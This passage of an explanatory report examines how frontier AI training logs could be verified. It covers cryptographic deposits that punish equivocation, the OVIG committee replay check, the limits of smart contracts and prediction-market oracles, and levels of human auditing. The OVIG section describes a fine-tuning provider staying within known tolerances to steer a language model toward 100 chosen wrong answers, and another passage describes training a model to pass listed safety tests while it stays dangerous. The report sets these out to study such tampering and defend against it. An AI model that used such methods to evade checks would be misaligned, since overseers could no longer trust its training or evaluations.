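A fault like this could leave a large deposit exposed if nobody can change the contract, but a developer who can change it can also rewrite the rules. One compromise is to require approval from several parties and 30 days' notice of any change, so that readers can object. That delay would be far too long for an urgent repair, and a shorter one gives readers less protection. Readers also have to trust whoever approves the changes.

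### A deposit that two statements unlock

Detecting a conflict between log heads does not by itself punish anyone. In 2015, Ruffing, Kate and Schröder proposed a non-equivocation contract in *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!*, which takes money from a signer who makes conflicting statements. They designed it for Bitcoin. Bitcoin's simple scripts can check a signature or a date but cannot compare two log heads, so they made the conflicting statements reveal the private key to the signer's deposit.

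For the example log, it would work like this:

1. The developer creates a key pair and locks a deposit until an agreed date. Before that date, anyone who wants to spend the money needs both the developer's private key and that of a beneficiary, such as the regulator.
2. With each log head, the developer sends an accountable assertion, a string that ties the head to its position in the log.
3. Readers ignore any head without a valid assertion, and forward the assertions they receive to the beneficiary.
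4. If the beneficiary receives assertions for two different heads at one position, it computes the developer's key and takes the deposit.
5. If that never happens, the developer can withdraw its money after the agreed date.

The assertions use a chameleon hash, a hash function with a secret key. Anyone can compute the hash, but only someone with the key can find different inputs that give the same result. The developer picks a secret number α and publishes X = g^α, where g is a fixed public element of a group with q elements. The hash of a statement x with a second number r is

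g^x · X^r = g^(x + αr).

The developer fixes the hash value for each position in the log before it knows what the entry there will be. When the time comes to assert a statement x, it uses α to find the r that gives the fixed value. If it asserts both x0 and x1 at the same position, the two exponents must be equal:

x0 + αr0 = x1 + αr1 (mod q).

Anyone can then solve for the secret:

α = (x0 − x1) / (r1 − r0) (mod q).

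For example, take q = 101 and suppose the developer asserts statement 20 with r = 5 and statement 50 with r = 97. The numerator is 20 − 50 = −30, and the denominator is 97 − 5 = 92, which equals −9 modulo 101, so α = −30/−9 = 10/3. Dividing by 3 modulo 101 is the same as multiplying by 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which equals 1 modulo 101. The secret α is therefore 10 × 34 = 340, which equals 37 modulo 101.

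Both statements have the same hash. The first gives 20 + 37 × 5 = 205, and the second gives 50 + 37 × 97 = 3,639. Each leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 101, so the public value is g^3 for both. A reader who has seen only one statement would have to recover the exponent 3 from g^3 to find α. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it when q has 256 bits, as it does in Bitcoin.

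A dishonest developer might try to avoid the trap by fixing two hash values for day 58. To prevent this, Ruffing and colleagues arrange the positions in a tree of chameleon hashes, 64 levels deep, and make its root part of the public key. Two different values for day 58 must then lead to the same root, so somewhere higher up the tree two different inputs have the same hash, which reveals the key. Each assertion is 4,160 bytes and took about 9 milliseconds to create and 4 to check on the laptop processor they used for testing.

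### Extractability and secrecy

The scheme has to expose a signer who equivocates without exposing one who does not. Ruffing and colleagues define a property for each requirement:

- **Extractability:** no adversary with realistic computing time can produce valid assertions of two different statements for one position from which the secret key cannot be computed, except with negligible probability.
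- **Secrecy:** an adversary may ask for assertions of any statements at any positions. As long as it never obtains two different statements for one position, its chance of finding the secret key is negligible.

Extractability holds even if the signer chooses its keys dishonestly. Secrecy protects the honest developer, because readers who collect assertions for all 90 heads still cannot compute the key to the deposit. The proof of secrecy assumes that recovering exponents is hard and treats two of the hash functions as perfectly random. It covers a key used only for assertions, but the developer's key also controls a Bitcoin deposit. Ruffing and colleagues say they are confident that this combination is safe, but they have not proved it.

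Assertions can't replace signatures, because a reader who has an assertion for one position may be able to make a valid one for another position that shares the same leaf of the tree. The signing software therefore keeps a list of the leaves it has used and never uses one twice. The developer should also sign its heads with an ordinary key that is unrelated to the deposit. If the same key were used for both, equivocating once would let anyone sign entries in the developer's name.

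This mathematics is unnecessary on a ledger with a richer programming language. Ruffing and colleagues acknowledge that a contract there could accept two conflicting signatures as evidence and release the deposit, but in 2015 they thought such languages had yet to prove themselves. Today the simpler version is the better choice for a training log. The contract should pay a fixed beneficiary, because if it paid whoever submitted the evidence first, the developer could submit it from another account and recover its deposit.

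If there is only one head a day, readers could also do without a deposit and ignore any head that is not on the ledger. Deposits are more useful for statements that are too frequent to post there, such as a fingerprint of the weights after each of a million training steps.

### Losing the deposit by accident

An honest developer can lose its deposit if its log server is restored from a backup and signs a second head for day 58, as in the crash described earlier. The two assertions reveal the key. The software keeps a list of used positions to prevent a second assertion, but the list came from the same backup and did not include day 58.

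Secrecy offers no protection here, because it covers only signers who never assert two statements for one position. Ruffing and colleagues accept this outcome and suggest that a company could buy cloud storage backed by such a deposit, as insurance against accidental or malicious equivocation. This suits a customer who wants compensation whatever the cause, but it is much harsher as a penalty for cheating, especially if the deposit is large.

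The developer can reduce the risk by omitting the signing time from its log heads. A restarted server with the same data will then produce an identical head, and asserting the same statement twice reveals nothing.

The contract could also wait before it takes the money. Molina-Jimenez and colleagues recommend separating a contract's verdict from the action that follows it. A contract for the training log could record the violation immediately, freeze the deposit, and give the developer 14 days to persuade an arbitrator that a backup caused it. This is harder in the Bitcoin version, where the beneficiary can take the money as soon as it has computed the key. The arbitrator would have a narrow job, but both sides would still have to trust that person.

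### When the deposit is too small

Ruffing and colleagues assume that a signer will not equivocate if it expects to lose more than it gains. For a frontier developer, this can require a very large deposit. Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by showing investors a false log, would keep the money even if someone later exposed the false log, and expects a 50 percent chance that readers will compare heads. The deposit would have to exceed $4 billion. At 5 percent interest, locking up $4 billion for the 90-day run would cost about $49 million.

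The deposit also has to outlast the run. If the deposit expires on day 90 and an investor discovers the conflict on day 120, the developer has already withdrawn its money. Keeping $4 billion locked for five years would cost about $1 billion in simple interest, so a smaller deposit plus ordinary legal penalties is more realistic.

The choice of beneficiary matters too. A regulator might decide not to punish an important domestic company, and the foreign government would have no way to make it claim the deposit. Ruffing and colleagues offer a version without a named beneficiary. After the agreed date, the money goes to whichever miner, one of the operators who assemble Bitcoin's blocks, claims it first. A developer that also mines could win back its own deposit. If it controls a fraction f of all mining power, with f below one half, its chance of doing so is f/(1 − f). To impose an expected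 penalty p, the deposit d must satisfy

d ≥ p(1 − f) / (1 − 2f).

A developer with a quarter of the mining power would therefore need to deposit 1.5 times the intended penalty.

### Settling replay checks through a ledger

Deposits can also back up the replay checks that test whether training records are true. *OVIG*, the 2026 design in which a committee reruns random parts of a training job, is meant for a customer who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The procedure has five steps:

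1. The customer publishes the task, including the starting model, data, settings and random seeds, and posts hashes of the large files on a ledger.
2. The provider puts down a deposit and trains the model, saving its state at regular intervals. It then posts the Merkle roots of the final model and of the saved states.
3. A random value that appears only after these commitments determines which intervals the committee will check.
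4. Each committee member reruns those intervals. It then computes the gradients, the numbers that determine the next update, at both its own result and the provider's, and compares them.
5. If a majority accepts every interval, the provider gets its payment and its deposit back. Otherwise it loses the payment and some or all of the deposit.

Results from honest training vary slightly between chips, so the committee needs a tolerance. *OVIG* sets it by rerunning honest training on ten types of chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. It records the differences at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, because a single average could hide a large change to a few weights. It then triples these differences to get the limits.

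The experiments covered a language model with 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. They tested four ways for a provider to save computation or tamper with the work, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or using less precise arithmetic. The check caught every case and rejected no honestly computed interval in those tests.

In a harder test, the attacker knew the tolerance and tried to push the language model towards 100 chosen wrong answers. Without a check, 86 of the attempts succeeded, but none did when the attacker had to stay within *OVIG*'s limits. An older method that measures the distance between weights let all of them succeed when saved states were 2,000 steps apart. In a separate experiment, similar attacks changed the image classifier's overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary benchmark would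 probably have missed them.

Honest providers can also fail the audit. Limits calibrated on a set of mathematics problems wrongly rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals from another dataset. If each of 25 checked intervals independently had a 1.1 percent chance of failing, an honest provider would fail the audit about 24 percent of the time. The provider should therefore insist on limits calibrated for its own task. When the settings matched, even the stricter limits, before being multiplied by three, rejected at most 0.433 percent of honest steps.

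The overhead was modest in the paper's main example, a million-step job that trained only 25 million of the language model's parameters. Five committee members checked 5 percent of the intervals, which added 14.3 percent to the computation. The random audit used about 800,000 gas on a test network, or 1.3 percent of a current Ethereum block's gas limit.

*OVIG* also gives a formula for the amount L that a cheating provider must stand to lose:

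L > [(C − C′) + (1 − p)V] / (p − η) − R.

Here C is the cost of honest training, C′ is the cost of cheating, V is any further gain from cheating successfully, p is the chance of detection, η is the chance of rejecting honest work, and R is the payment for the job. In the paper's example, a deposit of $493 is enough when 5 percent of intervals are checked, but checking only 1 percent raises the required deposit to $2,436.

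The formula gives very different results for a frontier developer. Suppose it has $2 billion to gain, loses that gain if the committee catches it, saves nothing on training, and receives no payment from a customer. With η at 0.5 percent, if the developer can benefit by falsifying one interval, p is 5 percent and the deposit must be about $42 billion. If it had to falsify 59 intervals to benefit, p would be about 95 percent and a deposit of $106 million would be enough. The committee can lower the required deposit by checking more of the run, but then it has to do more training itself.

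### Who still has to be trusted

The ledger in *OVIG* stores commitments and settles payments. It cannot tell whether the provider trained the model properly, so the protocol relies on several assumptions about people and organisations:

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| A majority of the committee is honest | Three members out of five can approve a false run or take an honest provider's deposit |
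| Whoever sets the tolerance is honest | Limits that are too loose hide cheating, and limits that are too strict punish honest work |
| The provider keeps the evidence available | The ledger holds only hashes, so nobody can rerun an interval if the files are missing |
| Providers act to maximise their profit | One with political motives may accept the loss |

The committee is also supposed to verify the tolerance, so a dishonest majority could corrupt both the tolerance and the verdict. *OVIG* leaves the choice of committee members to other protocols.

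In a dispute, committee members also see the weights and training data for the intervals they check, so a frontier developer would have to trust them with its most valuable secrets. Few organisations could do the work, because each member would need 50,000 chips for four and a half days to rerun 5 percent of the example developer's 90-day run at the same speed. The obvious candidates are large cloud companies and rival developers, and a rival might gain from both the secrets and a guilty verdict.

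In *OVIG*, the customer decides what the provider should train and wants to know whether it did so. A frontier developer usually writes its own training plan, so the committee could confirm only that the developer had followed that plan. It would not check any training that the developer never registered.

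## Where a smart contract cannot replace the auditor

Even with a large deposit and an honest committee, a contract does only part of an auditor's work. It could replace the example developer's auditor completely only if five premises were true:

1. Programmers can write every one of the auditor's duties as a rule.
2. Every fact that the rules need reaches the ledger reliably.
3. Those facts can be public, or the developer can prove them in secret.
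4. Automatic penalties are enough to enforce the rules.
5. Nobody needs the power to change the contract.

### Duties that do not fit a rule

A regulator might ask whether the run used more than 10^26 operations. Once the parties have agreed on what to count, a program only has to compare the logged total with that threshold. The total on day 58 is 1.002×10^26, so the answer is yes.

The regulator might also ask whether the developer's safety case is adequate. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A program can confirm that the document exists, that the responsible officer signed it, and that every test it cites has an entry in the log. It cannot reliably check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

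Suppose the safety case is that the model cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon because it scored below 50 percent on a chemistry test. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the test questions match the problems that stop real amateurs. An expert might accept the argument for a model that only answers questions but reject it for the same model connected to laboratory equipment.

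Even if a defender of contracts breaks this judgement into smaller rules, somebody still has to decide that passing them amounts to safety, and has to reconsider when models change. The rules might include a maximum score on each of three tests and at least 200 hours of attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. Such rules are easy to apply and are the same for every developer, but a developer can train its model to do well on the listed tests while it remains dangerous in a way that nobody listed.

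Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, show how hard it is to write exact rules even when money depends on the wording. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two main platforms, disagreed over whether Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket decided it was, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

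Such trouble is fairly rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examined 185,550 Polymarket questions and found 1,549 clarifications by the questions' creators, fewer than one per hundred questions. Users disputed 1,604 of 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1 percent. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the observed challenges were to answers proposed too early.

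These figures support using rules for routine questions. However, a betting platform can choose questions it expects to be able to settle, while a regulator has to deal with whatever model a developer builds.

A contract can avoid judging whether a safety case is adequate by checking only whether an approved auditor has signed a statement that it is. Dargaye, Gürcan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Secure and Trusted-by-Design Smart Contracts*, apply this idea to European visas. Their contract stores each visa with the statements behind it, so a border officer who finds a problem can trace it to the authority responsible. They acknowledge that the consulate, which still issues the visa, remains a trusted third party. Storing the auditor's signed statement would likewise make the auditor easier to hold to account, but someone would still have to do the audit.

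### Two criteria for replacing a third party

The premise that every necessary fact reaches the ledger has a more formal test. Locher, Obermeier and Pignolet (2018), in *When Can a Distributed Ledger Replace a Trusted Third Party?*, describe an application in terms of its parties, its objects and the records that connect them. They call a true-or-false question about the records a predicate. They then state two criteria:

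- **Object creation:** every object either was defined at the start (t = 0) or came into being by consensus, meaning that the ledger's protocol validated its creation under an agreed rule.
- **Internal predicates:** every predicate is internal, meaning that anyone can always determine whether it is true by examining only the ledger's current records.

Locher and colleagues prove that a ledger can replace a trusted third party only if the application meets both criteria. If one party can create objects without the others' agreement, a person or group has to vouch for them. If an answer depends on something outside the ledger, a person or group has to report it truthfully. In either case, the participants have to trust that person or group.

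The theorems follow almost directly from the definitions, and meeting both criteria does not guarantee that a ledger will work. They are useful mainly because they make a designer list every object and question. For the example log, the list would look like this:

| Object or question | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log heads stored by the contract | Meets the object criterion | The contract adds them under a fixed rule |
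| Training runs | Fails the object criterion | The developer can start one without telling anyone |
| Chips | Fails the object criterion | Owners can acquire chips without the ledger's agreement |
| Did the registered key sign the head for day 58? | Internal | The key, head and signature are on the ledger |
| Does the posted total exceed 10^26? | Internal | The contract only has to compare two numbers |
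| Did the chips perform that many operations? | External | The answer depends on machines in a data centre |
| Does the log have full coverage? | External | An unlogged run leaves no record on the ledger |

If the maker, the buyer and the regulator all had to sign each addition to the list of chips, no single company could add an imaginary chip. But they could still leave out a real one, and somebody would have to check that each serial number belonged to a physical chip.

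Bitcoin meets both criteria because its coins exist only as records on the ledger. Most of the other applications Locher and colleagues examined fail at least one. Their closest parallel to a training log is a market for solar power, in which smart meters report how much energy each household produces. A hacked meter can report a false figure, and an owner who installs two meters one after the other can count the same energy twice. Locher and colleagues conclude that questions that depend on sensor measurements will remain external. An operation counter on a chip is also a sensor, and the developer might tamper with it or route work around it.

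The law can turn some external questions into internal ones. In another of their examples, everyone recognises a ledger as the final authority on who owns land, so recording a sale makes the buyer the owner. A legislature could similarly make the logged operation count legally binding. That would settle which figure applies without changing the model. The developer that logged 9×10^25 operations would be below California's threshold, even though its model would be as capable as one trained with 1.56×10^26.

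A better defence relies on zero-knowledge proofs. If the developer posted a proof that the logged steps followed its committed procedure, the contract could check the proof on its own. However, the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs another sensor, a device on the network cables, to confirm that the work took place. The proof also covers only runs that the developer registered.

### How outside-data feeds work

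A contract that needs an external fact gets it from an outside-data feed, a service that reports facts to the ledger. Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways of obtaining an answer, which would apply to the example as follows:

| Source of the answer | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads fixed data sources | Counters on the chips report operations | It cannot interpret evidence |
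| An operator's staff | Inspectors report what they found | Everyone has to trust the operator |
| Anyone who puts down a deposit | A member of the public claims that the run passed 10^26 | The answer may be wrong, so someone has to check it |

The inspectors in the second row would be doing an auditor's job. Relying on the public is therefore the more serious attempt to avoid one, and Polymarket does this through a service called UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) and Nechepurenko describe the procedure:

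1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit.
2. Others have a set period, between two hours and two days, to challenge it. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. On Polymarket, a first challenge restarts the process with a new request for an answer.
4. A further challenge can send the question to the holders of UMA's digital token. They submit hidden votes and reveal them later, and the whole vote takes two to four days. Each holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they have staked, and those who vote incorrectly lose part of their stake.

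For most questions, the threat of a challenge is enough to deter dishonest answers at very little cost. Problems arise with the few questions that reach a vote.

### Disputed settlements

In March 2025, Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed settling the market as "Yes", although no qualifying agreement existed. Others challenged this, but a vote upheld it. ForkLog, citing the journalist Colin Wu, reported that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

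A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so other holders must have voted "Yes" too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, offers a possible reason. Voters do best by agreeing with the majority, whether or not it is right. They usually agree on the truth because it is the obvious choice, but they may abandon it if they see large holders backing another answer. At the time of the survey, the five largest UMA accounts controlled 45.6 percent of the votes.

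A larger dispute followed in June 2026 over a market on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The two governments announced a memorandum that promised a permanent end to military operations but left 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that more than 99 percent of the voting power had backed "Yes" by 17 June. That day, President Trump told reporters that the agreement was a memorandum of understanding and that the United States might resume bombing. The market settled as "Yes".

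According to CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*, users had traded $177 million on the 15 June deadline alone. A trader who lost money calculated that seven token holders had cast 50.3 percent of the votes. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that nine holders had half the voting power. Critics also said some voters appeared to have bet on the outcome.

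The Iran dispute is weaker evidence of manipulation than the Ukrainian one, because the memorandum contained language supporting both sides. But it shows the problem with a contract that has to apply a word like "permanent". A vote on whether a safety case was "adequate" would have the same problem.

Even a plain factual question can depend on a detail that its writer overlooked. The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May 2026 but disclosed the sale only in June. A Polymarket market on whether the company would sell any by 31 May settled as "No". Two traders sued Polymarket, arguing that it had added a requirement that the sale be publicly confirmed by the deadline, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

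A training log could produce the same dispute. If the run passed 10^26 operations on day 58 but the developer logged this on day 75, a contract that checked on day 60 whether the run had passed the threshold would have recorded "no". The rules would have to specify whether the date of the computation or the date of the entry counts, and what happens to results that later evidence contradicts.

Some questions need an outside source even when the event is recorded on a ledger. One Polymarket contract concerns activity in bitcoin wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor. Anyone can see a transfer, but the contract relies on the company Arkham to identify which wallets are Nakamoto's. In early December 2026 the contract was in final review after users had challenged two proposed "Yes" answers, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi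 Wallets Into Final Review*.

### What it costs to buy a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues calculate how much money must back a vote to make manipulation unprofitable. If π is the most that anyone could gain from a wrong answer, and α is the share of the votes needed to decide it, the voters' combined deposits must be at least

r = π / α.

Whoever controls the vote then has at least π to lose. According to *SoK*, 65 percent of the votes is enough to pass an answer in UMA. If the example developer would gain $2 billion from a false finding that its run stayed below 10^26, the voters would have to deposit a total of $2 billion / 0.65, or about $3.1 billion.

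That pool could not safely back two such questions at once. A group with 65 percent of the pool could falsify both answers, gain $4 billion and lose only its $2 billion in deposits. Liu and colleagues therefore assign each voter a share of every question's requirement and check that the shares total no more than the voter's deposit. Two questions of this size would need about $6.2 billion in deposits.

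The calculation assumes that dishonest voters lose their deposits. Under UMA's rules, the winning vote defines the correct answer, so dishonest voters who win keep their deposits. The system relies partly on the expectation that a corrupt vote would make the tokens less valuable. But *SoK* points out that a lower token price also makes the next attack cheaper.

Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can take the deposits of voters who backed a wrong answer and use them to compensate users. Their proof assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always correctly identifies the dishonest voters. This is a sensible way to save the reviewer's time, since most questions would never be appealed. But it still needs a reviewer, and somebody would almost certainly appeal in a dispute worth $2 billion.

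The proof also assumes that voters can find the right answer from public evidence. In a simulation based on past Polymarket and UMA data, rewards below $500 per question were enough for 99 percent of the questions the protocol accepted, even when checking was expensive. That might pay for a few hours of reading news reports and the market's rules, but not for replaying a frontier training run. Without access to the developer's records, voters could not check a sealed log however much they were paid. They would have to guess how others would vote, and the most obvious answer to agree on might be the one in the developer's press release.

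### Facts that have to stay secret

Auditors often need to see things a developer cannot publish, such as unreleased weights or test questions about weapons. Li concluded that an ordinary contract cannot replace a third party that keeps secrets. One of Li's examples is a private key generator, which uses a master key to produce every user's private key. If a contract stored the master key, anyone could read it and decrypt all the users' messages.

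An auditor's questions may need only short answers, which the developer could prove without revealing the data. For example, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a sealed total exceeds 10^26 without disclosing the total. But the proof needs an exact statement, so it can't help with a duty that nobody can write as a rule.

Li proposes a more flexible repair that combines a contract with enclaves. In the example, it would work like this:

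1. The developer encrypts its chip count and operation total, and sends them to the contract in a transaction.
2. An enclave decrypts them along with the contract's stored data, applies the rules and encrypts the result.
3. The ledger's operators agree on the encrypted result and store it.
4. The regulator decrypts the answer with its own key.

In some versions every operator has an enclave, while in others separate machines do the secret work and send the results to the ledger.

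This arrangement has one advantage over giving files to an auditor. In Li's design, anyone who wants to read the secret data has to send a public transaction first, so the developer could see each time the regulator opened the sealed chip count. An auditor with a copy of the file could reread it without anyone knowing.

The main loss is that outsiders can no longer check the contract's work by rerunning its code, as they can with an ordinary contract. Here the operators agree on encrypted data, and only machines with an enclave and the right keys can check what it contains. Li notes that an enclave's signed statement shows where a result came from, but users cannot tell whether somebody has compromised the enclave. Several enclaves could repeat the work and compare results, but each would need the same secret keys, which would give a thief more places to steal them from.

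As with any enclave, everyone also has to trust the chip's maker. Li adds that the service confirming which chips are genuine is centralised and opaque, and that someone who compromised it could register fake chips and steal the contract's secrets. Some information remains public, including who sent each transaction. A rival could see that the developer had filed something on day 70, and might guess from an unusual filing that there had been an incident.

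A domestic regulator will often find it simpler to use an auditor with a duty of confidentiality than a system of enclaves. Enclaves make more sense for narrow, frequent questions, such as whether the day's total is still below an agreed limit.

### Penalties and orders

Automatic penalties have an advantage over human enforcement. A contract that has received two conflicting log heads can take the developer's deposit the same day, regardless of the company's political connections, while a regulator may delay for years.

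Forfeiting a deposit does not stop a developer from continuing the violation. Suppose the developer has deposited $1 billion and earns $50 million a day from a model that it should not have released. After 20 days its earnings cover the loss, and every further day is profit. If the model is helping people make weapons, the penalty does not protect the victims. A regulator that stops the deployment on the first day prevents most of the harm and removes the profit.

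| Remedy | What the contract can do | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeit a deposit | Transfer the money | Evidence of the violation |
| Stop a deployment | Publish an order | People or machines that obey it |
| Disclose a hidden test result | Release material that the developer has already submitted | Assurance that the material is genuine |
| Withdraw a false approval | Mark it as invalid | Customers and regulators who act on the change |

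Locher and colleagues give an example of a smart contract that cannot carry out its own order. The contract may state that a website belongs to the buyer once the buyer pays, but the buyer does not control the address until the company that registers it updates its records. A deployment order would likewise take effect only if the developer and its cloud providers carried it out.

Engineers could close part of this gap by making servers run the model only while the contract renewed a daily permit. The order would then take effect within a day on those servers. Somebody would still have to confirm that no copy of the weights was running elsewhere. A mistaken order could also shut down a model that hospitals relied on, so the parties would probably want someone able to override it.

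Ordering disclosure is even harder for a smart contract. The developer could submit encrypted test results in advance and share the key among several people, who would release it if the contract recorded a violation. But unless someone had checked the file, it might contain invented results or blank pages. A court can order the developer to produce documents that nobody thought to request beforehand, and can ask employees whether anything is missing.

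Liu and colleagues' proposed remedy has a similar limit. A successful appeal takes money from dishonest voters but does not reverse the settlement. This may be acceptable for a bet, because the losers mainly want compensation. But a false finding that let a developer release a dangerous model would have to be reversible. The Strategy case also suggests that participants who think they were cheated in an automatic system will go to court, even if the contract does not mention the courts.

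### Who can change the contract

A contract that nobody can change is attractive because nobody can bribe or threaten an official into rewriting it. Supporters sum up this view as "code is law". The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, was an early test of it in 2016.

The contract had a bug that made it send money to an investor before reducing that investor's balance, so an attacker could request the same money repeatedly. In June 2016 the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $50 million at the time. Because a simple bug caused the theft, Dargaye and colleagues cite it as evidence that contracts need formal checking.

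Most of Ethereum's community rejected a strict reading of "code is law", under which the attacker had only used the contract as written. In July, operators adopted new software that moved the money to another contract, from which investors could recover it. A minority refused the change and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic. The people who ran the ledger could therefore overrule a supposedly unchangeable contract, but only with wide agreement.

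After a split of this kind, both ledgers would contain the same earlier log heads, but the developer could then post one head for day 58 on the first ledger and a different one on the second. Each head would look like the only one for that day. The parties would need a rule for which ledger counts, and they might disagree about it when the operators were already divided.

Most designers would rather give a few people emergency powers than rely on the whole community. The code that connects Polymarket to UMA lets administrators pause a question, reset it, or settle it themselves after a safety period. It also allows changes to the list of administrators. Nechepurenko cautions that the code shows what administrators can do, not how often or why they have done it.

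If administrators of the training log had the same powers, they could declare that the example run had stayed below 10^26, whatever the signed entries contained. They would again be a trusted third party, and anyone who stole enough of their keys would gain those powers.

The parties could limit the emergency key to a 14-day pause and require five of nine holders to approve it. Even this narrow power could help a dishonest developer. Suppose the developer's deposit expires on day 120, and the holders pause the contract from day 110 to day 124. If an investor finds a conflicting head on day 115, the contract cannot accept the evidence until day 124, when the developer is free to withdraw the money. A pause should therefore extend every deadline by the same length of time. Somebody with broader powers would still have to repair the bug.

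Laws also change. If California's legislature raised its threshold to 10^27, an unchangeable contract would keep enforcing the old figure. The parties could start a new contract, but someone would have to decide when to switch, and the old one might still hold the deposit. A contract meant to last for years needs someone who can change or replace it, so the parties have to choose whom to trust with that power and how tightly to limit it.

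### Looking where no rule points

An auditor also has to decide where to look. Suppose an engineer mentions in an interview that some colleagues have been working at night on a cluster in another state. The auditor finds no site in that state on the developer's list of chips, so she asks for the company's electricity bills and then visits. A cluster of 10,000 chips, at about one kilowatt each, would draw around 10 megawatts, far more than an ordinary office.

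None of this evidence was on the ledger, and no rule required the auditor to ask about that state. Even if all five premises were true for the written duties, the contract would miss the cluster, because it can apply its rules only to what people submit.

A smart contract could help by choosing sites for random visits or paying rewards for tips. The visits would cover only listed sites, however, and somebody would have to judge whether a tip was credible, since it might come from a rival or an employee with a grudge. Employees may also be unwilling to post an accusation on a public ledger, where even an anonymous account could reveal who wrote it. They might instead tell an auditor who promised to protect them.

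The auditor's next question often depends on the last answer. If the engineer says the cluster was for weather forecasting, the auditor can ask the forecasting team whether it has ever used those chips. A programmer could write a rule for that question after hearing the explanation, but could not foresee every explanation a company might give.

Taken together, these limits divide the work on the example log as follows:

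| Audit task | Role of a contract | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Store log heads and check their signatures and order | Replaceable | All the evidence is on the ledger |
| Compare the posted total with 10^26 | Replaceable | It is arithmetic once the parties agree on what to count |
| Choose training steps for a replay check | Replaceable | A fixed rule can use public randomness |
| Replay those steps | Assisted | The contract can record the results, but the work needs secret weights and data |
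| Check a sealed figure against a limit | Assisted | A proof or an enclave has to handle the secret |
| Penalise conflicting log heads | Assisted | The contract can freeze the deposit, but someone has to judge whether a crash caused the conflict |
| Confirm that the chips did the logged work | Assisted | Sensors can report it, but someone has to inspect the sensors |
| Confirm that the list of chips is complete | Not replaceable | An undeclared chip leaves no record on the ledger |
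| Judge whether a safety case is adequate | Not replaceable | The answer depends on expert judgement about a particular model and its use |
| Stop a deployment or compel disclosure | Not replaceable | This takes legal authority over people and machines outside the ledger |
| Repair the contract or adapt it to a new law | Not replaceable | Someone has to decide what the new rules should be |
| Interview staff, follow tips and visit unlisted sites | Not replaceable | No rule can specify every place to look |

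## What human auditors add and how they fail

People still have to do the work that a smart contract does not do, such as judging a safety case or following a tip to an unlisted site. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as outside verification of its safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep, secure access to information the company does not publish, including model internals, records of how it allocates its chips, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff.

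They want auditors to examine the whole company. A developer usually has many versions of a model, including some for particular customers and some that only employees use, so an auditor who approves the public version may miss a riskier one. A fingerprint in the example log would identify the weights the auditor tested, but she would have to find out for herself what else the company was running.

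The authors say that auditing in this sense does not exist yet. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably benefit if it existed.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. The dates are their January 2026 estimates, and the last two assume large investments soon.

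| Level | Typical length and access | Would it expose a hidden training run? | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to one system and a few internal documents | No, because the auditor largely accepts the company's statements | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months, with samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews | Not if the company conceals it | Early to mid-2026 |
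| 3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | A major one, if the compute accounts are good enough | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections by several teams | Even a fairly small one | Possibly late 2027 |

At the first level, an auditor would almost certainly miss the example developer's false total of 9×10^25 operations. At the second, she might notice that the chips seem to be working at 58 percent of their expected speed and ask why, but a well-prepared lie could satisfy her. The foreign government would want the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues have in mind for agreements between rival states.

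Tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure appears only at that fourth and strictest level, alongside inspectors and hardware tests. Brundage and colleagues say that a zero-knowledge proof could make an auditor unnecessary, but only for data and operations that the parties have specified in advance.

They describe the third level as at least very difficult today and the fourth as infeasible. Late 2027 looks optimistic for a regime that must rule out deliberate deception, because the zero-knowledge system for training won't have a deployable proof of concept until mid-2029, by its designers' own estimate.

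They estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and audits at the other levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. Even the highest figure is much less than the $49 million in interest on the $4 billion deposit in the earlier example.

### Who may audit, and who must

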